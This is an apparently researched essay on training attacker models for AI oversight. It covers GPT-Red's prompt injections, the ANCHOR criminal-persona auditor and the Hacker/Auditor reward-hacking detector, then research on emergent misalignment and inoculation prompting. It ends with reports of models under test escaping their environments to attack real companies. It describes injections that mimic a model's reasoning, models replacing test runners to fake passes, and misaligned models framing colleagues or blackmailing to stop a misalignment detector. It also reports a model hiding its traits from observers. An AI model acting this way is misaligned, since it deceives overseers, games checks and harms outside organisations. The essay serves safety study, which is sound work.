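OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole sets of tasks from training, including all agentic coding. The table gives several published measures of how often attacks still succeeded.

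| Attacks | Success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios, averaged over attempts | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

Earlier models were much more vulnerable. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older GPT-5 model. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attacks that imitate reasoning, which worked on GPT-5.1 in about 95% of cases. The planted text resembles the notes a model writes to itself while working, and the target mistakes it for a conclusion it has already reached.

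OpenAI's web page dates the first use of GPT-Red's precursors in training to GPT-5.3, while OpenAI's paper dates it to GPT-5.2. The difference doesn't affect comparisons with GPT-5.1, which came before both models.

An attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of success even when the success rate per attempt is low. The Decoder puts the remaining success rate for stronger injections at about 3.8%. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a target that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a similar one. OpenAI also ran the competition test without the other protections used around a deployed model, so it expects real attackers to succeed less often.

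A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably find more attacks that work, and OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers. The results for human-written attacks partly avoid this problem, but people wrote those attacks for older models. OpenAI says robustness is still far from solved.

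The gains don't seem to have come from making the model less useful. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and general ability, and reports no loss in normal capabilities.

### What training adds to a general model

GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two indicates how much the special training added. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it had the practice tool. GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of practice attempts, and it also tended to make more attempts.

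OpenAI compared the two models again on ten tasks that neither had trained on. In each, the attacker had to make a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, leak private data. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and apply lessons from earlier tasks, and the researchers ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded at harder ones. Ten tasks give only a rough idea of the difference. If GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to write an attack, part of the gap would reflect willingness rather than skill.

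These results suggest that a developer can find many of the easier flaws with a general model and good tools. The special training seems to matter most for the harder flaws. That makes GPT-Red valuable for defence, but anyone who obtained it would also gain an ability that GPT-5.5 lacks.

General training can also produce a great deal of attacking skill. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model in these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws.

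In one experiment, Anthropic asked models to turn known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, from the previous generation, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. It could also find flaws on its own. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got working exploits overnight this way.

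Two benchmarks from university researchers, made with some help from industry, give a more exact comparison. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report the results:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Running any code the attacker likes inside V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21 of 41 flaws | None with the same set-up |
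| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw, within two hours | 157 of 898 flaws | 15 for Opus 4.6 |

The main ExploitGym test switched off some of the defences that real systems use, so models would succeed less often against a fully protected target. In ExploitBench, one other model succeeded on two flaws, but only with its developer's own supporting software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview also succeeded 69 times by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one, and the main score excludes these successes. A model that finds an easier attack than the test's designers planned is useful to a security team but harder to confine to an assigned target.

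Outside testers support the claim that the skill is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier frontier models, and the research group Epoch AI called it a major advance in exploit development. Neither finding establishes where the skill came from. The claim that it arose from general training is Anthropic's own, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out ordinary coding tasks that happen to teach some of the same things. For instance, finding out why a program crashes is part of both debugging and writing an exploit.

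Anthropic's explanation is plausible because software gives clear feedback. A tool that detects memory errors can confirm whether a flaw is real, and when Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them were genuine. A model that learns to write code, run it and investigate failures is already practising most of the steps needed to find such flaws. Prompt injection is different because the attacker has to learn how another model reacts to text. GPT-Red's results suggest that general training had left considerable room for improvement at this skill.

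How a model acquires attacking skill affects what its developer can do about it. OpenAI chose to train GPT-Red and could put the added skill into a model it never releases. If Anthropic's account is right, it had no such choice with Mythos Preview, because the hacking skill came with the coding ability that customers want. Declining to train red-teaming models would not remove the part of the hazard that comes with coding ability.

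### What is left when training ends

A programme like GPT-Red leaves its developer with a hardened product, a stock of attacks and an attacker model. In GPT-Red's case, the hardened product is GPT-5.6, which learned to resist injections by being rewarded for finishing its task despite an attack. It was not rewarded for writing attacks, but it might still have learned something about how they work, and robustness tests would not measure that.

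The stock of attacks is text, so it is easy to copy, but the attacks work less often as targets improve. When OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.2, they worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on the later ones. Old attacks are therefore most dangerous to people who still run old models. Keeping the attacks secret may not protect these people for long. OpenAI notes that another research group independently discovered the attacks that imitate reasoning at about the same time. OpenAI has also published several of GPT-Red's attacks in its paper, with examples of GPT-5.6 resisting them.

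The attacker model is more valuable than any collection of its attacks because it can write new attacks for new targets. OpenAI designed GPT-Red to work on unfamiliar models and systems, and found that a few examples or general guidance were enough to steer its choice of strategy. These abilities would be just as useful to a criminal, so OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys.

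Keeping GPT-Red separate from public products stops customers from drawing out its attacking skill through them. It doesn't stop someone from stealing the model's weights, misusing it from inside the company, or training their own attacker, and OpenAI has published the method. According to The Next Web, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers who built GPT-Red, told MIT Technology Review that a person could not easily train such an attacker. The computing power required and OpenAI's large collection of training tasks support his claim for now, though neither would stop another large AI company.

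### A hacker that trains a detector

Developers can also use an attacker temporarily to train an overseer that has no attacking ability. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to stop models from exploiting the reward models that score them during training. A language model called the Hacker looks for answers that get high scores without deserving them, and a small classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise those answers.

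The Hacker's training maximises the average value of this quantity:

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β KL(Hacker ‖ original model)

Here x is the prompt and y is the Hacker's answer. The first term, R, is the reward model's score, which pushes the Hacker towards high-scoring answers whether or not they are good.

In the second term, A is the probability the Auditor assigns to the answer being genuine. The logarithm of A is zero when A is 100% and becomes steeply negative as A falls, so the term penalises the Hacker for getting caught. With the weight λ set to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.05 when A is 90% and about 1.15 when A is 10%. The larger penalty would more than cancel a score of 0.9.

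The last term penalises the Hacker for moving too far from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. β, set at 0.1, controls how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the Hacker might win with gibberish that happens to score well, which would teach the Auditor little about realistic cheating.

The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and also benefits from its judgement of past answers. It learns from answers that people preferred, which count as genuine, and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the researchers select as suspicious only those that outscore the preferred answer and differ unusually from the rejected answer in the reward model's internal activity. They also save tricks that the Auditor missed and train it on them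 again. This keeps the Auditor from adapting only to its latest opponent, as having many defenders does for GPT-Red.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it to train a new model. They multiply each reward by the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a power of 2 for most tasks and 3 for coding. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With a power of 2, a genuine answer with the average probability would keep about 79% of its reward and an exploit about 4%, so the model would gain little by cheating.

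In one test, Llama-3.1-8B cheated on 56.9% of coding tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning. When trained with the Auditor, it cheated on 18.4% and solved slightly more tasks properly. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, resulted in cheating on 32.3%. The main experiments used models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the internals of a reward model that stays fixed, and it may miss bad answers that resemble good ones inside that model.

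Beigi and colleagues also varied λ, the strength of the Hacker's reward for evading detection, which gives some direct evidence of how much attacking skill oversight needs. After training with λ at 0.1, the cheating rate on coding tasks was 29.6%, compared with 18.4% at the usual 0.5. Doubling λ to 1.0 reduced cheating only to 17.5%, and the model solved fewer tasks. A more evasive attacker therefore produced a better overseer, but with diminishing returns.

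The Auditor has 25 to 50 million parameters and outputs only a probability, so it can't write an exploit. A cheater with a copy could still use it to check whether an answer would pass. The Hacker can write exploits, but a developer could delete it once the Auditor is ready. OpenAI has more reason to keep GPT-Red, which it wants to use to attack each new product.

The Hacker may learn more than its trainers intend. Beigi and colleagues found that a Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers more often when a user disagreed. The rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the Hacker was not rewarded for this. Training on sycophancy also raised cheating on code, from 4.2% to 28.3%. This is evidence that exploit-finding can spread from one kind of reward hack to another, at least in small models. It doesn't show that a model trained on reward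 hacks would become better at breaking into computers.

### An auditor that plays criminals

The auditor in *ANCHOR* imitates a person who wants an AI agent's help with a crime. The developers considered ordinary models unsuitable because such models aren't deceptive enough to resemble a determined criminal and may refuse to take part in an audit involving serious harm. Training therefore had to make the auditor more willing to take part, as well as better at deception.

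The developers started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on 598 examples, written by another model, of how a manipulative, deceptive or callous person might respond in settings such as work, family life and finance. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reword criminal requests. Half of the reward depended on keeping the original harmful intent, 40% on whether a test model complied with the reworded request, and 10% on using the right format. The reward for keeping the intent, like GPT-Red's validity check, is meant to stop the auditor from avoiding refusals by asking for something harmless.

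For longer audits, the developers put the trained model inside an agent that plans a project, inspects the target's files and chooses a new approach whenever the target refuses. They based the projects on crimes from US court records and simulated the target's applications, such as email and databases. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every direct request, but it complied with the agent in all 30 test projects, after an average of about 20 turns. The seven other models tested also complied every time.

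Without the special training, the original Qwen model refused to write a harmful plan in all ten test cases, so no audit could continue. The trained auditor completed all ten. This shows that the training made the model willing to attack, but not how much skill it added, because the original model never tried. Skill also came from the surrounding software. When the developers removed the trained model's set of strategies, it completed only two of the ten cases.

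Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated much less with Petri, Anthropic's general auditing tool, than with ANCHOR. It refused Petri 79% of the time. Giving Petri the same court-based crimes, role-play instructions and a stronger auditor model did not help. Petri is usually used to find subtler misbehaviour that nobody has asked for, so the comparison doesn't show that ANCHOR is the better auditor in general. It does show that an audit can badly underestimate the danger from a persistent criminal if the auditor is reluctant to play one.

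ANCHOR's fine-tuning was also tiny compared with GPT-Red's training run, which suggests that making a capable model willing to attack may take far less training than making it exceptionally good at attacking. The developers acknowledge that others could use their strategies to bypass safeguards, but they released the framework publicly, arguing that companies can use it to find and fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

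The fine-tuning may have changed more than the auditor's behaviour during audits. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the developers gave the fine-tuned model a standard questionnaire about manipulativeness, callousness and narcissism. Under ordinary conditions, it scored low. When the developers told it that the results were only for internal use and it could be honest, it scored high on all three traits, including narcissism, which the training examples had not targeted. The original model, when only told to play such a character, scored high under both conditions.

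The developers concluded that the fine-tuned model had learned to hide its traits from observers, as a malicious person would. A questionnaire is weak evidence for that, since the reassurance may have prompted the model to answer in character. But if the conclusion is right, relying on the model's own reports about its audits would be unwise.

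## Whether a model taught to find loopholes uses them unasked

An overseer should look for exploits when its developer asks and leave them alone otherwise. Training can give a model the skill without that restraint. Researchers have found that trained models vary widely in how often they exploit flaws unasked. Some studies have also found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general, but other researchers have failed to reproduce this.

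### Skill and habit

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment that measured models' skill at finding exploits separately from their tendency to use them. The group assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program really works. The easiest exploit is to put a particular phrase in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the right answers from the same inputs it passes to the program, so the program can replace those inputs with ones whose answers it knows. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as log files or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out each exploit.

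The researchers fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. When given the problems with no mention of exploits, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%.

The two models were equally skilled, yet one cheated unasked at least five times as often as the other. Learning to find exploits can therefore create a habit of using them, but doesn't always, so the developer has to check each model.

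The experiment was small, and all the new exploits involved coding problems with flawed checkers. Fine-tuning also mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so the 35% does not all reflect new skill. The models learned by copying examples, which is different from learning by trial and error. When EleutherAI tried reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, the models picked up reward hacking very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for it.

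In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by reinforcement learning on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable scoring, and both models discovered hacks on their own. In one set of tasks, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always signals success.

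The trained models also tried to cheat much more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess match against the program Stockfish. In another test, the researchers expected the model to take more processors than it was allowed, but it instead did the long calculations before the timer started. But the models often gave up after trying the first exploit they thought of, even when a better one was easy to find. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, without becoming determined to exploit everything. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a stronger drive.

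### Loopholes in laws and contracts

Those exploits were nearly all in software. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model trained to score well under social rules would start exploiting gaps in them. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real rules that were later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments to see whether a model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those cases in invented worlds.

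The model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan. A second model works out what actions the plan involves, simulates the results and gives the plan a score. The instructions never tell Qwen to look for loopholes. Its reward for each plan is:

reward = e + q if e is above 0, and 0 otherwise

Here e is 0 if the plan is malformed or breaks a ban added earlier in training, 0.5 if the plan is allowed but doesn't beat the best score so far, and 1 if it does. The other term, q, runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the plan against others written at the same time. A plan that beats the best score and ranks first in its group therefore earns 2. After each round, the software writes a new ban for every loophole that worked, so the model has to find others.

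In one system, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. It suggested buying a cheaper ticket to a further city, with a connection at the traveller's real destination, and skipping the last flight. It advised taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final stop, and keeping the frequent-flyer account off the booking. This one plan matched nine of the ten loopholes that later amendments closed.

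The table gives the share of known loopholes that the trained model and an untrained copy each found when they wrote the same number of plans.

| Rule systems | Untrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Real rules | 53.75% | 61.25% |
| Planted loopholes | 44.15% | 51.95% |
| The same loopholes in invented worlds | 60.60% | 52.10% |

The model had most of the ability before training, and training made its results worse in the invented worlds. Training helped more with persistence. An untrained model that was given the same kind of growing list of bans as the trained one found only 42.81% of the loopholes in the real rules. The skill also carried over between rule systems. In the best case, a model trained only on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the planted cases.

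Ordinary safeguards did little. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. The trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes in its own plans as exploitative when asked to review them. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found.

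The results come from a simulator, and another model judged whether each plan matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. The models trained directly on social rules, so the experiment doesn't show that an overseer trained on coding exploits would look for gaps in tax law. A customer who asks for the cheapest trip may welcome a loophole, but an overseer that looked for loopholes in its own instructions would be harder to trust.

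### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow training has much broader effects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with a reply containing insecure code and no warning about it. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends the experiment.

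Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggested that the request explained the bad code, so the model had no reason to infer that the code's author was malicious. This result is encouraging for red-teaming, in which the developer asks for the attacks.

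Reward hacking is closer to an overseer's work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through training documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Claude's real training that were vulnerable to those cheats. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the resulting misalignment was strong and appeared in all of Anthropic's tests. The model cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged safety research.

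Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training system, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models could cheat on competition programming problems in three ways, including ending the program before the tests could run. They learned to cheat in most runs, but the misalignment was inconsistent.

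Most of the misaligned behavior appeared in two tests. In one, the model works at a trading firm and could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. In the other, it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. When the prompt described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, the four most misaligned models had average misalignment rates of 4.0% to 6.4% across all the tests. The worst of them framed the colleague in 27% of trials.

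A small model, Olmo 7B, did worse when it learned about the cheats from documents. It framed the colleague in 65% of trials after one training run and in 39% after a second run of the same training. When it had both the documents and the description in its prompt, it did so in 71% of trials in one run. A comparison model trained with no chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, hardly changed when it learned about the cheats from its prompt.

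In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Once the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time, and its misalignment rose as the cheating began. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, found essentially no broad misalignment. Their models scored about zero on Anthropic's tests, apart from some failures on the blackmail test that Kimi had already shown before training, and the auditing tool Petri detected no significant change in GPT-OSS. The researchers also tried to induce misalignment by telling a model that had already learned to cheat never to do so. It soon resumed cheating but did not become more broadly misaligned. Both models could become misaligned, and did when the researchers fine-tuned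 them on bad examples as Betley and colleagues had done.

Nobody has explained why the results differ. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their three cheats were too easy to memorise, and that a wider variety would force a model to learn a general tendency to exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov used a much wider variety and got less misalignment, which counts against that idea. They suggest instead that documents about reward hacking, which their own models were not trained on, may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that is linked to malice.

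*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make an OpenAI model broadly misaligned, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight, which would be enough to make an overseer useless. In a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. This matters for red-teaming because developers often use models that won't refuse to attack.

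### A bad character or a familiar setting

Researchers disagree about what the model learns. Wang and colleagues argue that it takes on a bad character. They used sparse autoencoders to find a feature inside GPT-4o that they linked to toxic characters. Strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. After training, some of OpenAI's reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

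Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They argue that the harm spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the new training data. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After the harmful training, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

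Li and colleagues also found that training data written as program code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as ordinary conversation. This is presumably because the test questions were conversational. The correlation of −0.73 is somewhat inflated, since they used whichever layer of each model gave the strongest correlation, but the pattern held across many layers.

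Neither account is conclusive. Wang and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by changing the feature directly, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But when Li and colleagues took an internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. That is hard to explain if all such models share a single bad character. If Li and colleagues are right about distance, an overseer is most likely to misbehave on tasks that resemble its training.

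### Giving permission during training

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the harm by asking for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, which would normally teach it to do both. In one version, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they tested that model without the instruction, it answered in English but often still used capitals.

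The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general choice of language. An instruction to be malicious seems to work the same way. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code greatly reduced misaligned answers to other questions, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed.

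A developer who wants to prevent the exploits themselves has to name them in the training prompts. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programs that cheated. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass the visible test and fail on everything else, the model ended up cheating less and writing more correct programs than when the prompts were ordinary. The wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, changing the first word of one instruction from "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

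These experiments used fine-tuning, but results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues cut misalignment by 75% to 90% with inoculation, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The models still cheated, but the cheating harmed their other behaviour much less. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with Llama models, finding that inoculated models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. In their experiment, the highest rates of blackmail and framing came from runs with inoculation prompts, though they trained only one small model, once with each prompt.

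Developers can also punish cheating when they detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with inoculation prompting, and the best methods produced models about as capable as ones trained where cheating was impossible. Penalties would suit a grader, whose job doesn't require cheating, but they make no sense for a red-teaming model, whose job is to exploit the target.

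Jose and Stastny tried to prevent a model from becoming misaligned when it later learned to cheat. They created about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a way for developers to find and patch flaws, similar to how a developer might describe an overseer's job. After training on these documents, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view under pressure. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

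The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better. Still, a developer should not take an overseer's approving description of its work as evidence that the training was safe.

### Models that look clean until a cue appears

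Inoculation and other remedies may also hide misalignment from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well until a prompt resembles its harmful training, then misbehaves as broadly as a model that received no remedy.

The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, because developers also train on mixtures of good and bad data. They asked the trained models a standard set of questions, then repeated the questions with an instruction to write each answer as Python text. The instruction was harmless but resembled the coding examples. The table shows how often these models, and models given two other kinds of training, gave misaligned answers.

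| Model and training | Ordinary questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as Python text |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as Python text |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for | Near 0 | 7.1% | Mention of a class |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0 | 0.41% | Answer as Python text |

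The third row makes Betley and colleagues' teaching example less reassuring. Asking for the insecure code had kept the model well behaved on ordinary questions, but some misalignment came back when the prompt resembled the original requests. The effect depends on the model, and GPT-4o showed almost none of it. In the last row, later training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment, even when the prompt resembled those requests.

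Inoculation has a similar weakness, because the inoculation prompt can become a cue for the unwanted behavior. So can quite different prompts, which a developer could not easily guess in advance. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the researchers told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". In another experiment, telling a model never to adopt an unexpected character brought back the character that inoculation had suppressed.

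Similar internal states may explain this better than similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during training. This fits Li and colleagues' finding about distance, but the evidence is again correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

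Training on the model's own outputs reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, using a prompt that asked for false answers. Some copies learned from false answers written by GPT-4.1 itself, and others from answers written by Qwen. When later given the same prompt with unrelated questions, the copies trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for those trained on Qwen's. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers in the copies trained on GPT-4.1's answers. Training on a model's own answers probably changes the model less, so less can go wrong. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

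Including the reasoning behind each answer also helped. After DeepSeek learned from another model's answers alone, it gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training examples included the other model's reasoning, which explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own attempts and reasoning, which may be part of why inoculation worked well at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues used only fine-tuning, so they could not test this directly.

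However, reinforcement learning does not rule out the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where it worked as an agent.

### Why an overseer may be a hard case

None of these researchers trained a model for oversight and then looked for hidden misalignment, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference. Unlike most models, an overseer works every day with material that resembles the worst parts of its training. A red-teaming model, for example, routinely writes attacks inside simulated environments, much as it did in training. If training has left it with conditional misalignment, this work could trigger it.

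Red-teaming models often work in environments called "sandboxes" or "simulations", and even these words can cue bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that its developers had taught to associate bad behaviour with an invented word for a quarantined environment. Its misalignment score then rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when prompts mentioned a "sandbox", and to 0.43 when they mentioned a "simulation".

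The ordinary tasks that OpenAI mixed into GPT-Red's training do not settle the question, because in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing in good data left misalignment that appeared only in response to a cue. Still, there are reasons to expect less trouble. GPT-Red learned by reinforcement from its own attacks, which its developers had asked for, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models came to cheat often without becoming malicious.

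A developer can check for this by testing the overseer in its normal working conditions. For example, the developer could give a red-teaming model a real assignment where it could exaggerate its results or tamper with its own scoring, then compare its behaviour with that of the same model before the attack training. The test should not be recognisable as a test, because the model might then behave better than usual. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo model that it was under evaluation, its behaviour improved more than when they told it to act ethically, though the samples were small.

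The fault is hard to repair when the setting that triggers it is also where the overseer needs its exploit-finding skill. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes teaching an inoculated model to answer the same way with or without the inoculation prompt. Careless use of this method on a red-teaming model could also teach it to stop attacking. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt only to examples with the bad behaviour. It gives the clean examples varied prompts, including some that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt, so that fewer phrases will act as triggers. An overseer's developer could similarly include many examples in which the model sees an exploit and honestly leaves it alone.

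### Paying a model to report the flaw

Another proposal is to reward a model for reporting flawed tests. During reinforcement learning, the model would have a tool for declaring that a test can be cheated and explaining how. A correct report would earn more than a perfect score, perhaps 110%, so in the leap-year example a model that reported the flaw would outscore one that exploited it.

To make reports easier to check, the proposal asks for a demonstration. The model would describe the exploit and submit two nearly identical answers, both plainly wrong, of which only one passes. For instance, it might submit a leap-year function that always returns "no", and the same function with an extra line that ends the program early and signals success. Neither function can recognise a leap year, so if the second passes, the test is flawed. Several judge models would examine the evidence, and a human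 security expert would confirm their decision and have the test fixed. If the demonstration failed, a separate model trained as a skilled reward hacker could try to make the exploit work.

A model might still file false reports to try to fool the judges. An occasional mistake would carry no penalty, but frequent false reports would. After a report was rejected, the model would get the same task again without the reporting tool, and the judges would compare its new answer with the report. If it used the exploit it had described, it would receive a large penalty, and the developer would learn that the test was flawed after all. To catch dishonesty, the developer would include some tests that are almost certainly secure, where any report is suspicious, and others with a known flaw, where a model that passes may have cheated.

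The scheme would reward a model for finding and disclosing flaws, which is what people want from an overseer. But a model that can edit its own tests could plant a flaw and collect the bonus for reporting it. The checks above might miss this, so the judges would need to know who created each flaw.

Under the proposal, the model would practise looking for exploits in every task and building working examples of them. Asking for this explicitly during training should make the model less likely to do it elsewhere, but the proposal's author doubts the tendency would disappear. The author expects the method to work better than inoculation prompting but concedes that it might improve the model's hacking skill, which a less honest version of the model or a dishonest user could abuse. The idea is untested, and outside researchers would find it hard to test without help from a leading AI company.

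## When models under test attacked real systems

An AI model can harm outsiders while doing the job its developer gave it, even if nobody has stolen it or means any harm. Tests of hacking skill are especially risky because evaluators want to see the most a model can do, so they remove safeguards that would block its attacks and score it only on whether it succeeds. That leaves only the test environment to keep the model away from real systems, and in several tests in 2026 the environment failed to do so.

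The worst case came in July, when OpenAI models taking the hacking benchmark ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had attacked real organisations. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

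### The benchmark

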